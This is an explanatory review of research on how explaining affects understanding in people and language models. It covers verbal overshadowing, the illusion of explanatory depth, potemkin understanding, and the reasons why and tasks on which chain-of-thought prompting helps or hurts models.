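Schwartz and Black (1999) had people close their eyes and tilt a glass, imagining water in it, until the water would just pour out. People correctly tilted a narrow glass further than a wide one, including many who had given the wrong answer in words. They seem to know how water behaves in a way they can use when tilting a glass but not when reasoning in words. The study shows that someone who relies on verbal reasoning alone can miss an answer they could have found another way. It doesn't show that talking destroys this knowledge, because it compared imagining an action with making a judgment.

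### How well each effect has held up

| Effect, from best to worst supported | Main evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Describing a face after a delay makes people worse at recognising it | All 22 laboratories in the second round of the replication found it | They all used one video and one line-up |
| People judge the water glasses better by imagining the tilt | Schwartz and Black's experiments | It compares imagining with judging, not silence with speech |
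| Giving reasons makes preferences worse | The studies of jams and posters | The samples were small, and a good choice is hard to define |
| Stating or looking for rules impairs artificial grammar learning | Reber (1976); Fallshore and Schooler | Other researchers did not find it, and the test of stating rules had 21 people |
| Talking impairs insight | Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993) | Later studies found no special harm to insight |
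| Distraction improves complicated choices | Dijksterhuis (2004) | A large replication and a meta-analysis found no reliable support |

The middle rankings are the least certain. The jam result ranks above the artificial grammars mainly because the poster study supports it with a different measure, and a large replication of either could easily reverse their order. Describing a face straight after seeing it would also rank in the middle. Its effect on correct choices is probably real, but it is only about 4 points and may be due entirely to caution.

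## Does trying to explain reveal gaps in understanding, in people and in models?

People who try to explain how a zip works tend to find that they understood it less well than they thought. Learners need some signal like this, because they have no reason to fill a gap they haven't noticed. The weaker physics students in the 1989 study rarely noticed gaps in their understanding.

### Rating a zip before and after

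Rozenblit and Keil reported the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, they first taught people to rate understanding from 1 to 7, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. People then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a can opener and a zip. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, used much the same procedure and took a new rating after each step. They asked, for example, how pulling a hand pump's handle brings air into the chamber.

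People rated their understanding lower after explaining than before. General overconfidence could produce such a drop, so Rozenblit and Keil also tested other kinds of knowledge. The drop was much smaller for facts, such as capital cities, and for stories, such as film plots. Ratings for procedures, such as cooking pasta, did not drop.

The result for devices has held up. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it again in three preregistered studies with 607 people in total. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, had 240 people try to explain a device, and their average rating of how well they understood it fell from 3.99 to 3.60. That is a drop of about 0.2 standard deviations, so the typical person becomes only a little more modest.

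The contrast with other kinds of knowledge is less well established. *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, found an illusion for familiar film plots but not for common procedures. When one of its experiments added procedures to the list of things to rate, people showed no illusion about anything on the list. Perhaps a zip seems harder to understand when people rate it alongside something they know how to do.

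### Why mechanisms?

One likely reason is that people confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. People can use the same question to ask about either. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (Zemla and Corral, 2024) gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker and doesn't want an explanation of radio waves.

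Zemla and Corral had 329 students rate how well they understood 41 devices. Half saw a picture of each whole device, and the other half saw it with its parts exposed, such as a stapler in six pieces. The average rating was 5.37 with the whole device and 4.22 with the parts. Ratings were lower with the parts for every device except a spray bottle, where the two groups hardly differed. These students had not explained anything, but the gap between the groups is about three times the drop that Meyers and colleagues found after participants explained.

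Silk-Eglit and Kurtz varied the question instead of the picture, asking some of their 83 students to rate their general understanding of a zip and a hand pump, and others to rate how well they understood the physical workings. The more specific question reduced the illusion for the zip and removed it for the pump. Their combined analysis treated each student's ratings of the two devices as coming from different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

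The ratings can't have fallen only because people misunderstood what they were rating. Rozenblit and Keil showed participants a detailed explanation of a mechanism before the first rating, so they should have known what a high rating meant. In their later experiments, Meyers and colleagues told people before both ratings that understanding meant being able to give an unbroken chain of causes, and the ratings still fell. Rozenblit and Keil also found the illusion for earthquakes and tides, which nobody operates, though it may have been somewhat smaller there. They concluded that confusing knowing how to use something with knowing how it works was only a small part of the cause.

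Familiarity probably contributes as well. Rozenblit and Keil found that people initially rated their understanding higher for devices with more of their parts in view. But people can see a part without knowing what it does. The important parts of a bicycle are all visible, yet in a study by Lawson most people could not correctly place the pedals, chain and frame.

People also have little reason to correct their beliefs about mechanisms in everyday life. Someone who tries to cook pasta will find out whether they know how, but they can use a zip for decades without noticing that they don't know how it works.

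### How much of the drop comes from explaining?

Meyers and colleagues tested whether a failed explanation shows people the particular gap they have just run into. They had people explain one thing and then re-rate their understanding of all six things on their list. In the second and third experiments, another group copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything.

| Average drop in rated understanding | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
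|---|---|---|---|
| The thing people had explained | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| The five things they had not explained | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| All six things, after copying a text | Not tested | 0.19 | 0.15 |

People who had explained how a helicopter works also became less confident that they understood how zips work. In the third experiment, the list included snow, earthquakes and international trade, and the effect still carried over between topics.

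Copying the text also lowered people's ratings, so some of the drop comes from rating twice. People often give higher ratings the first time, whatever happens in between. In the second experiment, the drop for the explained device was larger than the drop after copying, but only just, on a one-sided test. In the third experiment, the two drops were almost the same. More people also seem to have dropped out when asked to explain, which could have distorted the comparison.

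There is still some evidence that people notice specific gaps. The Waterloo thesis used ChatGPT to score people's explanations. People's ratings of their own understanding fell more when their explanation was worse than their first rating had implied, but only for the thing they had explained. The thesis concludes that failing to explain something shows people what they don't know about it and also makes them feel, for a while, less knowledgeable about most other things. If so, a student who loses confidence after a bad explanation may not have learned what to study next.

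### Explaining a policy

If explaining a policy makes people less sure that they understand it, it might also make their opinions of it less extreme. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) asked 198 Americans about six policies, including a flat tax and raising the retirement age. Each person rated their understanding of all six, explained how two would work, and then rated their understanding of those two again. The average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45, about as much as it does for devices.

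People also rated their position on each policy from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly in favour). Fernbach and colleagues measured extremity as the distance from the midpoint, so 0 is neutral and 3 is the most extreme. Among the 87 people who rated their position both before and after explaining, average extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28. These people might have felt obliged to back down after a poor explanation, so the other 111 rated their position only afterwards, and their average extremity was 1.19.

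A second experiment compared 47 people who explained how policies work with 65 who listed reasons for their position. Listing reasons did not make people's opinions more moderate, and it only slightly lowered their ratings of their understanding, mostly among those who couldn't think of a reason. This makes sense, because someone can support a flat tax because they think it is fair without knowing how it would work. In a third experiment, people who had explained the mechanism gave less money to political advocacy groups.

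The effect on opinions has not replicated. Crawford and Ruscio (2021) ran two preregistered replications of the second experiment, with 306 and 405 people, and one of the third, with 343. People again reported less understanding after explaining how a policy works, but none of the key effects on opinions or behaviour was statistically significant. FORRT's replication database entry for the study, *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, also lists a failed replication by Walker and colleagues from 2023.

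These results support the claim that explaining policies lowers people's confidence in their understanding, but not the claim that it moderates their views. A person may discover that they can't explain how a flat tax works and still want one. Similarly, a learner who notices a gap in their understanding still has to work to fill it.

### Models that can define a concept but fail to use it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) describe a different kind of mismatch in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when it had to write in the scheme, it chose words that didn't rhyme, though it seemed to recognise this when asked about them.

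They call this "potemkin understanding", after the Potemkin villages, façades supposedly built to hide that there was nothing behind them. They argue that exams work because human misunderstandings are few and regular, so a teacher can detect them with a few well-chosen questions. For example, someone who wrongly believes that a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables (the correct pattern is 5, 7 and 5) will get haikus wrong in the same way every time.

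In mathematical terms, let *f* be a person's or a model's interpretation of a concept. For every relevant piece of text *x*, such as a poem, *f*(*x*) is 1 if the interpretation counts *x* as valid and 0 if it doesn't. Call the correct interpretation *f\**. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions *S* that picks out the people who understand:

If a human interpretation has *f*(*x*) = *f\**(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f\**.

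A model has potemkin understanding if it gets everything in *S* right but *f* still differs from *f\**. The exam that works for people fails for such a model, because the model can misunderstand the concept in ways no person would.

Mancoridis and colleagues measured this by first asking seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined them correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly by judging examples, writing new ones and editing existing ones.

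The published scores for judging examples can look worse than they are, because the researchers doubled the error rate so that 1 would mean guessing. Their overall score of 0.55 means that the models got about 28% of these questions wrong, when guessing would get 50% wrong. This table undoes the doubling:

| Model | Wrong when judging examples | Wrong when writing examples | Wrong when editing examples | Disagreed with itself about its own example |
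|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 25% | 23% | 29% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 27% | 41% | 43% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Llama 3.3 | 29% | 43% | 36% | 10% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 7% |

The last column comes from a separate test. The researchers had a model write either an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a new query whether the text was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about a third of the time. This suggests that it didn't just have a consistent but mistaken idea of the concept, since it would then have agreed with itself.

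DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model in the table, rarely contradicted itself. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini also rarely did, at about 2%. But DeepSeek-R1 was not clearly better than DeepSeek-V3 at using the concepts. Gemini 2.0, which is not a reasoning model, was also fairly consistent, so it's unclear from these figures whether a chain of thought prevents the problem.

### Would people do any better?

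A person who can define a concept can't always use it, though the argument depends on the claim that they can. The adults learning English who explained grammar examples became better at stating the rules but no better at using them. Many students could likewise define the sunk cost fallacy and then disagree with an expert about whether a particular online post contains it. Some of the test questions required this kind of judgment about posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

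Mancoridis and colleagues respond that people who understood the concepts would not make these mistakes, and they give examples. Some of the examples are convincing, since few people who know what a rhyme is would make GPT-4o's mistake. But examples chosen by the researchers can't show how often people would fail on the whole set. People would have to take the same test to measure that.

The researchers also considered whether a definition is too easy a keystone, since a teacher might want to see a student apply a formula a few times before believing the student understands it. When they also required models to judge several examples correctly, this made only a modest difference to how many concepts the models then passed. However, to pass, a model had to answer ten more questions correctly, and even someone who gets 95% of such questions right would get all ten right only about 60% of the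 time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), if the mistakes are independent.

The formal definition is just as strict, since one wrong answer makes *f* differ from *f\**. A person who knows the rule for haikus but once miscounts a syllable would fail it too. The error rates are more informative than the definition, because an error rate of 40% when writing examples is hard to explain as occasional slips.

In another test, the researchers had models write new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answer them, and then grade the answers. Claude, for example, wrote a question about two people whose father's grandfather and mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answered that they were third cousins but then did not grade its own answer as correct. Across nine models, the grades were wrong about 31% of the time.

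Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, since a model may also fail to spot its own wrong answers. But the test can count other errors as misunderstanding too. The researchers also told the models to write slightly wrong answers, to check that the grader didn't approve everything. A model that accidentally wrote a right answer and then graded it as right would count as having misunderstood the concept. o3-mini's grades were wrong about a third of the time, although it almost never contradicted itself about its own examples, so the two tests seem to measure rather different things.

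The study gives good evidence that models from 2024 and early 2025 could define some concepts much better than they could use them. It gives weaker evidence that no person fails in the same way. Models have improved a great deal since then and could now fail this way much less often.

### Asking a model how well it understands

These tests compare a model's definitions with its later answers, whereas the zip experiments compare two ratings by the same person. To repeat the zip experiments with a model, a researcher would have it rate its understanding of a concept, explain the concept, and rate its understanding again. The model should also do the copying task that Meyers and colleagues used, since being asked twice might be enough to change its rating. A drop in ratings would be useful only if it was largest for the concepts that the model couldn't apply.

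*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) examined a related question in six models, most of them much newer. The models tried to work out which answer a teenager had written, then were told which one it was and had to explain their reasoning. They blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more often than any other model, and opened 108 of them with thanks. Yet in separate sessions, it had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence of the six.

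DeepSeek V4 admitted its mistake, but its explanation was not in the context of the other sessions, so it could not improve the answers there. Those answers therefore don't show whether the model can learn from explaining a mistake. As the paper notes, a better test would give the model a new version of the task in the same session, with its explanation still in the context. The results do show that an explanation can sound self-critical without indicating how reliable the model will be next time. Whether such an explanation gives the real cause of the mistake is a separate question.

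### Why a model may not get stuck

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) questions whether it is safe to take a fluent explanation as a sign of understanding, as people often do, when it comes from a language model. Language models can produce logical, confident explanations in the right technical vocabulary with or without anything like comprehension.

Trying to explain a mechanism is a fairly good way for people to find gaps in their understanding. Someone who doesn't know how the slider on a zip joins the teeth may stop or write something vague when they reach that step, and either can alert them to the gap. A language model can write "I don't know", but missing knowledge doesn't force it to stop, because it can always produce another token. For example, its training text probably included many definitions of slant rhyme, so it can write a good definition even if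 it can't reliably tell which pairs of words are slant rhymes.

People in the zip experiments could use the device but not explain it, while the models could explain the concept but not use it. Asking for an explanation therefore tests people on their weaker skill but models on their stronger one.

The difference between people and models isn't absolute. Students can memorise definitions they can't apply, and people who fail to explain one topic often also lose confidence in their understanding of topics they never tried to explain. Models can catch some of their own mistakes, as GPT-4o seems to have done with its rhymes. But GPT-4o noticed the problem when it examined what it had written, after explaining the rhyme scheme with no sign of trouble.

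Cascade, the program that simulated the physics students, looked for a new rule only when it couldn't derive a line. A model that writes a plausible sentence where a rule is missing may never look for the rule, and so may not learn it. A developer is more likely to find the gap by testing the model on new cases with known answers than by asking it to explain the concept again.

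## Why does writing out steps help a language model, and is it the same kind of help?

Language models often answer better when they write an explanation first, even though a fluent explanation is poor evidence that they understand something. Lombrozo gives an example in which GPT-4, asked whether 420 is 60% of 700, answered no, then worked out that 0.60 × 700 = 420 and corrected itself. Its only new input was its own text, so it is not obvious why the second answer was better.

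### From a prompt to a training method

In 2022, Wei and others gave models a few sample problems with the working written out. In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. An ordinary sample answer gave only the total, 11, while the new kind also showed that 2 cans of 3 make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11. Lombrozo recounts that models given the worked samples did considerably better on new word problems, especially complex ones. Han, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, note that the gains appeared mainly in models with more than about 100 billion weights, so the prompt format was not enough by itself.

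OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that the first results that made the company confident it could scale up the training of reasoning models came in mid-2023.

### Joining facts that never appeared together

One explanation is that writing out steps lets a model connect facts that rarely appear together in its training text. A page about France usually names its capital, and a page about Paris usually describes the city's climate, but few pages about France describe the climate of its capital. To give that climate directly, a model must connect two things it has rarely seen together. If it first writes that the capital is Paris, it can use two connections it has seen many times, from France to Paris and from Paris to its climate. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, use the term "locality" for this tendency of things that strongly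 influence each other to appear together in training text, in small overlapping clusters.

In an invented example, some of a model's training text describes whether each village has a harbour (A) and a fish market (B). Other text describes whether each village has a fish market and serves fresh crab (C). No text mentions both harbours and crab, and a harbour affects whether a village serves crab only by making a market more likely.

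- 90% of villages with a harbour have a market, compared with 20% of those without a harbour.
- 80% of villages with a market serve crab, compared with 10% of those without a market.

How likely is crab in a village with a harbour? Going through the market gives:

P(C | A) = P(C | B) × P(B | A) + P(C | not B) × P(not B | A)

= 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

A model that can't connect harbours with crab may answer with the overall rate for crab. If half of all villages have a harbour, then 55% have a market and the overall rate is 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.485. The model would give the same answer for a village without a harbour, where the correct answer is 0.24.

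Each chain of thought covers only one term of this sum. In about nine attempts out of ten, the model writes that the village has a market and then puts the chance of crab at 80%. Otherwise it writes that there is no market and puts the chance at 10%. The average over many attempts comes to 73%, which is why Prystawski and colleagues averaged ten attempts per question.

Researchers trained small models from scratch on ten artificial worlds, each with 100 yes-or-no variables, some of which influenced others. They then tested the models on pairs of variables that never appeared together in the training text. When that text showed small clusters of variables that really influenced one another, writing intermediate values made the models' estimates much more accurate. The models did about as well with steps they chose themselves as with the ideal ones.

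Steps hardly helped when the training text showed nearly all the variables at once or grouped largely unrelated variables together. Irrelevant steps didn't help either, and longer chains did not noticeably improve accuracy. When two related variables had often appeared together in training, direct answers were already almost perfect.

The village example oversimplifies direct guessing. In the experiments, direct guesses were close to the overall rates mainly in models trained on unrelated clusters. Models trained on related clusters made direct guesses well away from the overall rates, though these were still less accurate than their step-by-step estimates. The artificial worlds are also much simpler than language. Prystawski and colleagues add that their account applies less well when the prompt contains worked samples, as it did in the tennis-ball experiment.

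If locality is the reason writing out steps helps a model, people get a similar kind of help. The driver heading for the off-limits car park also had to bring two facts together before acting on them. People also experience the world in small clusters, since they mostly see and hear what is near them. But the driver drew a conclusion from facts they already knew, while the physics students learned rules that were not in their textbook. Locality doesn't explain how a model could do the same as the students.

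### More work than one pass allows

Another explanation concerns how models compute. Almost every language model is a transformer, a network with a fixed number of layers. To produce a token, the model passes information through these layers once. Each layer can do many calculations in parallel, but a calculation in which each step depends on the previous result may run out of layers.

A ball is under one of five cups, and someone reads out a long list of swaps and asks where the ball ends up. The effect of each swap depends on the ones before it, so a model with a fixed number of layers can't follow a long enough list without writing anything down. If the model writes "now under cup 3", that text becomes input to the first layer, and the model can use all its layers again for the next swap. Writing out the remainders in Euclid's method helps in the same way.

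Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) explain the theory behind this in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*. A transformer that answers directly can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length, provided the circuit can grow wider. Under standard assumptions, the cups problem is outside this class. A transformer can solve problems outside this class if it writes a long enough chain of thought.

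The nearest human counterpart to a model writing out steps is working on paper. Someone who multiplies 24 by 36 and jots down 144 and 720 no longer has to hold those numbers in mind. The notes make the calculation easier, but few people would call them an explanation, and writing them may not improve the person's understanding of multiplication.

Written steps don't remove every limit. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Yiu (2026) tested twelve models on tasks that require tracking something as it changes. On one such test, the models scored 17–42% with a chain of thought and 76–94% when they could use tools. Without tools, accuracy fell below half somewhere between 19 and 31 steps. Occasional slips could produce much of this decline, since a model that gets each step right 98% of the time will get 30 in a row right only about 55% of the time. Yiu argues that accuracy falls faster than such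 slips would predict because the network is limited in how well it can keep track of earlier text.

### Do the words matter, or only the extra tokens?

In the human studies, people who explained the material often spent longer on it, so some of their advantage may have come from the extra time. Chains of thought raise the same problem, because a model does more computation when it writes more tokens. Researchers can control for this by replacing the steps with meaningless filler, such as a row of dots.

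Early tests found no benefit from filler in Claude 2 or GPT-3.5. Pfau and colleagues then showed that a transformer can in principle use it. One of their tasks was to find three codes in a list that add up to zero, adding each digit separately and dropping the tens. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three codes work, because 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. One method is to add up every pair and look for a third code that brings the total to zero. No pair's total depends on another's, so a network can compute them all at once if it has enough places to do the sums, and each filler dot provides one.

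A small model that Pfau and colleagues trained from scratch got every answer right with dots but failed without them, even after five times as much training. It learned to use dots only if its training also included written solutions that worked through the pairs in this way. It did not learn to use them from solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones, as they do in most human reasoning.

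Larger models have since picked up the ability without special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested DeepSeek V3 on four kinds of question:

| Task | Example | Correct without filler | Correct with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall a fact and add a number | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% | 72% |
| Recall two facts and add them | The atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21% | 24% |
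| Recall a name and give its last letter | The capital of the Indian state of Haryana | 61% | 70% |
| Solve a chain of equations | If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? | 31% | 61% |

Another model, Kimi K2, improved from 18% to 36% on the equations. Dots, counting and the alphabet all helped about equally on the Mozart type of question, but accuracy was about 10 points lower with scrambled numbers or letters. The filler also had to come after the question. This makes sense because a token can draw only on the text before it, so the model can't use dots that come before the question to work on it.

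Brauer and colleagues also decoded the numbers inside the network at each dot. When the model added two facts, the first appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the total just before the answer. When the model got the total wrong, both facts were usually still there but the total was missing. Like the driver on Wednesday, the model had both facts but had not combined them.

To check that the model was using this hidden work, they copied the internal state at the dots from one question into another. With 100 dots, the model gave the first question's answer 13% of the time on Mozart-type questions. More often, the copied state made that answer much more likely, but still not the model's top answer.

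But the dots don't seem to work as a silent chain of thought. On the equations, Brauer and colleagues found that with dots, the intermediate values formed in the same order through the layers as without them, but were spread over more positions. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the place where the model wrote it. This fits the theory. Dots let the network do more computation in parallel, but they don't carry any result back to the first layer, because the next dot is the same whatever the model has worked out.

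Some of the benefit of a chain of thought may therefore come from the extra tokens, whatever they contain. That share is probably larger on problems that split into independent parts. On problems like the cups, the text has to carry the result from one step to the next.

### Which tasks gain?

In *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2025), Sprague and others reviewed more than 100 papers and tested 14 models on 20 sets of questions. Chains of thought helped a lot on mathematics, logic and other symbolic tasks, but much less on anything else. On an exam covering many school and university subjects, direct answers were almost as accurate as answers with steps, unless the question or the response contained an equals sign.

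Serial computation explains this pattern well, since many steps in mathematics and logic depend on earlier ones. Locality explains it less well, because it predicts gains whenever a question links facts from different topics, even if no calculation is needed, as in the question about the climate of France's capital. Large models may have read so much that they have already seen most of the links people ask about. Locality may also matter mostly in small artificial worlds.

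The models in these tests mostly wrote steps because they were prompted to. Reasoning models have had far more practice at this, and they might benefit on a wider range of tasks. The evidence on potemkin understanding gives a little reason for doubt. On tasks that mostly don't involve calculation, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was not clearly better at using concepts than DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base. But both models are now old, and the comparison is hard to repeat on current models that don't let users turn reasoning off.

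### Reasoning without writing

The gain from a chain of thought also depends on how well the model does without one, and models are getting better at answering directly. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model, the version that comes out of pretraining, has a lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 4 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a forum post that collects evidence on the same question, also finds a strong correlation between lower perplexity and better reasoning without a chain of thought.

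One possible reason is locality. A model that predicts text better has probably learned more direct connections, so it needs fewer intermediate steps. If so, the tasks that benefit from written steps will change with each generation of models, and the 2025 results are better evidence about the models of that time than about the tasks.

OpenAI found that some changes to the network also improve reasoning without a chain of thought. One approach is to run information through the same layers several times before producing a token, so that the model can do more work in sequence without writing anything. GPT-6 Astra works this way, according to press reports that draganover cites. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) surveys this and other ways for models to reason internally.

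Models can also pass results forward in a form that isn't language. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts*, Gatmiry, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce lists of numbers between the question and the answer. The training problems got gradually harder and came with correct final answers, but no target values for the intermediate numbers. The models learned to add long numbers, determine whether a route connects two points in a network, and determine whether a set of digits contains an odd or even number of 1s. They did at least as well as similar models whose training had included the intermediate steps.

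This suggests that a model benefits from being able to store a result and reuse it, and that ordinary words are only one way to do that. Li and colleagues compare written reasoning to explaining one's thoughts aloud and internal reasoning to thinking silently. But a person thinking silently can still take one thought after another for as long as they like. An ordinary transformer that answers directly gets a single pass before its first token, so losing the text limits it more than silence limits a person.

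### The dispute over the analogy

Lombrozo groups chain of thought with human reasoning because they serve the same function. In both cases, the learner produces intermediate steps that lead more reliably to the answer. She says that the mechanisms surely differ and that models may only mimic human reasoning.

Han and colleagues take this further in a theoretical paper with no new experiments. They compare people and models by what a process achieves, such as finding an error, and set aside how a brain or a network carries it out. On that basis, they say that a chain of thought resembles self-explanation. They also say that better performance isn't always durable learning, and list four differences that they think explain many of the models' failures:

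- The same network writes the reasoning and checks it.
- A model can go on learning from its own output without checking it against the world, whereas people constantly get corrections from what they see and from other people.
- Models simulate events in symbols and have no experience of moving or touching things.
- Every extra step of reasoning costs computing time.

Other researchers reject the comparison. Kambhampati and others argue in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) that calling this text "thinking" is misleading and makes people trust answers too much. Some of the same researchers trained small models to solve mazes, using written records of a search for the route. Models trained on correct records sometimes wrote invalid steps and still reached the right answer. Models trained on records from other mazes did about as well, and in some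 cases better.

This is strong evidence that intermediate text can help without being valid reasoning, but the content can still matter. In the experiments by Prystawski and colleagues, only relevant steps helped. The maze models were also small and trained on a single task, so they may have learned to use the extra tokens in a way that a general model wouldn't rely on for arithmetic.

The sceptics are right that a higher score can't show that a model has explained anything to itself, since writing rows of dots raises scores too. But Lombrozo and Han and colleagues mostly claim a similarity of function, and that claim can still hold, despite the maze results, on tasks where the model does use the written steps to work out its answer. Examining a particular case of self-explanation makes it easier to judge whether this is the same function that self-explanation serves in people.

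### A chain of thought beside Cascade

Cascade, the program that simulated the physics students, learned from a worked example by getting stuck on a line it could not derive. Here is how it dealt with the unexplained minus sign, next to what a language model does when it solves a similar problem with a chain of thought:

| Stage | Cascade | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | Has a printed line that it can take to be correct | Usually has a question and no solution |
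| Getting stuck | Stops, because no rule gives the sign | Can always produce another token, and may write a sign without a reason for it |
| Going back | Looks for another way to derive the line, then concludes that a rule is missing | May write that something looks wrong and try again, with the earlier attempt still in the context |
| Guessing | Tries a loose rule about signs | May write a guess based on patterns from training |
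| Checking | Keeps the guess only if it leads to the whole printed line | Checks the guess against its own further working, unless it has a tool or a known result |
| Keeping | Stores a new rule and a record of how it derived the line | Keeps the text in the context for a while and leaves the weights unchanged |

Human self-explanation and a language model's written reasoning are most alike when they involve returning to earlier steps and guessing. Models using early chain-of-thought methods were poor at returning to earlier steps. In the Game of 24, a player has to combine four numbers to make 24, and a bad first move can make that impossible. Adding a search over alternative steps raised GPT-4's success rate from 4% to 74%, according to a 2023 study cited by Han and colleagues. Reasoning models now often try several approaches within a single chain of thought.

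Cascade and language models differ most in how they check their work. Cascade could test its guess about the sign against the printed line. A model that writes the wrong sign usually has no such line to compare it with, and the mistake becomes part of the input to everything it writes next. Han and colleagues cite evidence that models without outside feedback often fail to correct their errors and sometimes make their answers worse. GPT-4 did correct its mistake when calculating 60% of 700, but the calculation was easy and gave it a clear result to compare with its first answer.

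A chain of thought is therefore closer to Cascade solving a problem with rules it already has than to Cascade explaining an example. A model could come closer to explaining an example if a user gave it a correct solution with unexplained steps and asked it to explain each one, because it could then check its guesses against those steps.

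## Does chain of thought hurt models on the tasks where thinking hurts people?

Writing out steps made language models from 2024 worse at some of the tasks on which verbal thinking makes people worse, but it made no difference or helped on others. On questions about images, writing out steps no longer seems to hurt the strongest models of 2026, though it still hurts many smaller ones.

Liu and colleagues wanted to predict when a chain of thought would hurt a model's performance. Nobody can test every task that people give to models, so the researchers used psychology to find likely cases. They expected a chain of thought to hurt on tasks where thinking in words makes people worse, provided that models share the limitation that causes the problem in people.

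Liu and colleagues considered six tasks and expected chain of thought to hurt models on three of them, which involved artificial grammars, faces, and labels with exceptions. Words are poor at recording small differences between faces, and they suit broad, simple patterns better than complicated grammars or arbitrary exceptions. Models learn and generalise from language, so they probably have the same limits. On the other three tasks, Liu and colleagues thought people's difficulties came from something models don't share, such as a short memory.

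### Three tasks where models got worse

Each cell gives the result for direct answering, then the result with a chain of thought:

| Model | Letter strings judged correctly | Faces matched correctly | Passes needed to learn all the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% → 64.4% | 64.0% → 51.2% | 2.9 → 12.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% → 62.7% | 44.0% → 29.6% | 2.4 → 5.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% → 67.7% | 97.8% → 94.8% | 2.3 → 6.4 |
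| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% → 62.0% | 66.0% → 54.6% | Not tested |

In the grammar task, a model read 15 strings of letters that followed hidden rules and judged whether a new string followed them too. The task had 4,400 questions across 100 grammars, and guessing would get half the questions right. Four Llama models also scored lower with a chain of thought, by about 2 to 9 points.

In one failure, GPT-4o wrote that all 15 example strings had seven letters, though only six of them did. It then rejected a correct string because it had six letters. The simple rule the model had made up overrode whatever it had picked up from the examples. Telling GPT-4o to look at pairs of neighbouring letters, a better method for this task, raised its score only to 68%.

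In the face recognition task, a model saw a picture of a person and had to find the same person among five other pictures. An image generator produced the faces for the 500 problems, and all the faces in a problem fitted the same description, including age, eye colour and type of hair. Two weaker models not in the table scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Both did slightly worse with a chain of thought, though one of those drops could be due to chance.

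The last task adapted the experiment in which people sorted vehicles into two kinds. A number plate now identified each vehicle instead of its colour, and the climate clue was again right for eight vehicles out of ten. When GPT-4o answered directly, it usually got all ten right on its second or third pass. With a chain of thought, it did better on the first pass, when it had seen none of the vehicles before, but then stayed at about eight out of ten even after 15 passes. A learner who followed the climate clue and ignored the exceptions would get eight out of ten.

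### Three tasks without consistent harm

People who explain how two inconsistent statements could both be true become worse at noticing the inconsistency. A chain of thought often made models better at noticing it. On one set of statements, GPT-4o went from 53% correct to 94%, and Llama 3.1 70B from 56% to 82%. Liu and colleagues point out that the people in the original studies had no training in logic, while models were trained on a great deal of text about it.

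GPT-4o was already close to guessing, however, so it had little room to get worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 73% to 68% on the same statements, and Claude 3 Opus from 63% to 59%. Liu and colleagues suggest that these models may show something like the human effect. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which started slightly higher than Claude 3 Opus, improved by about two points.

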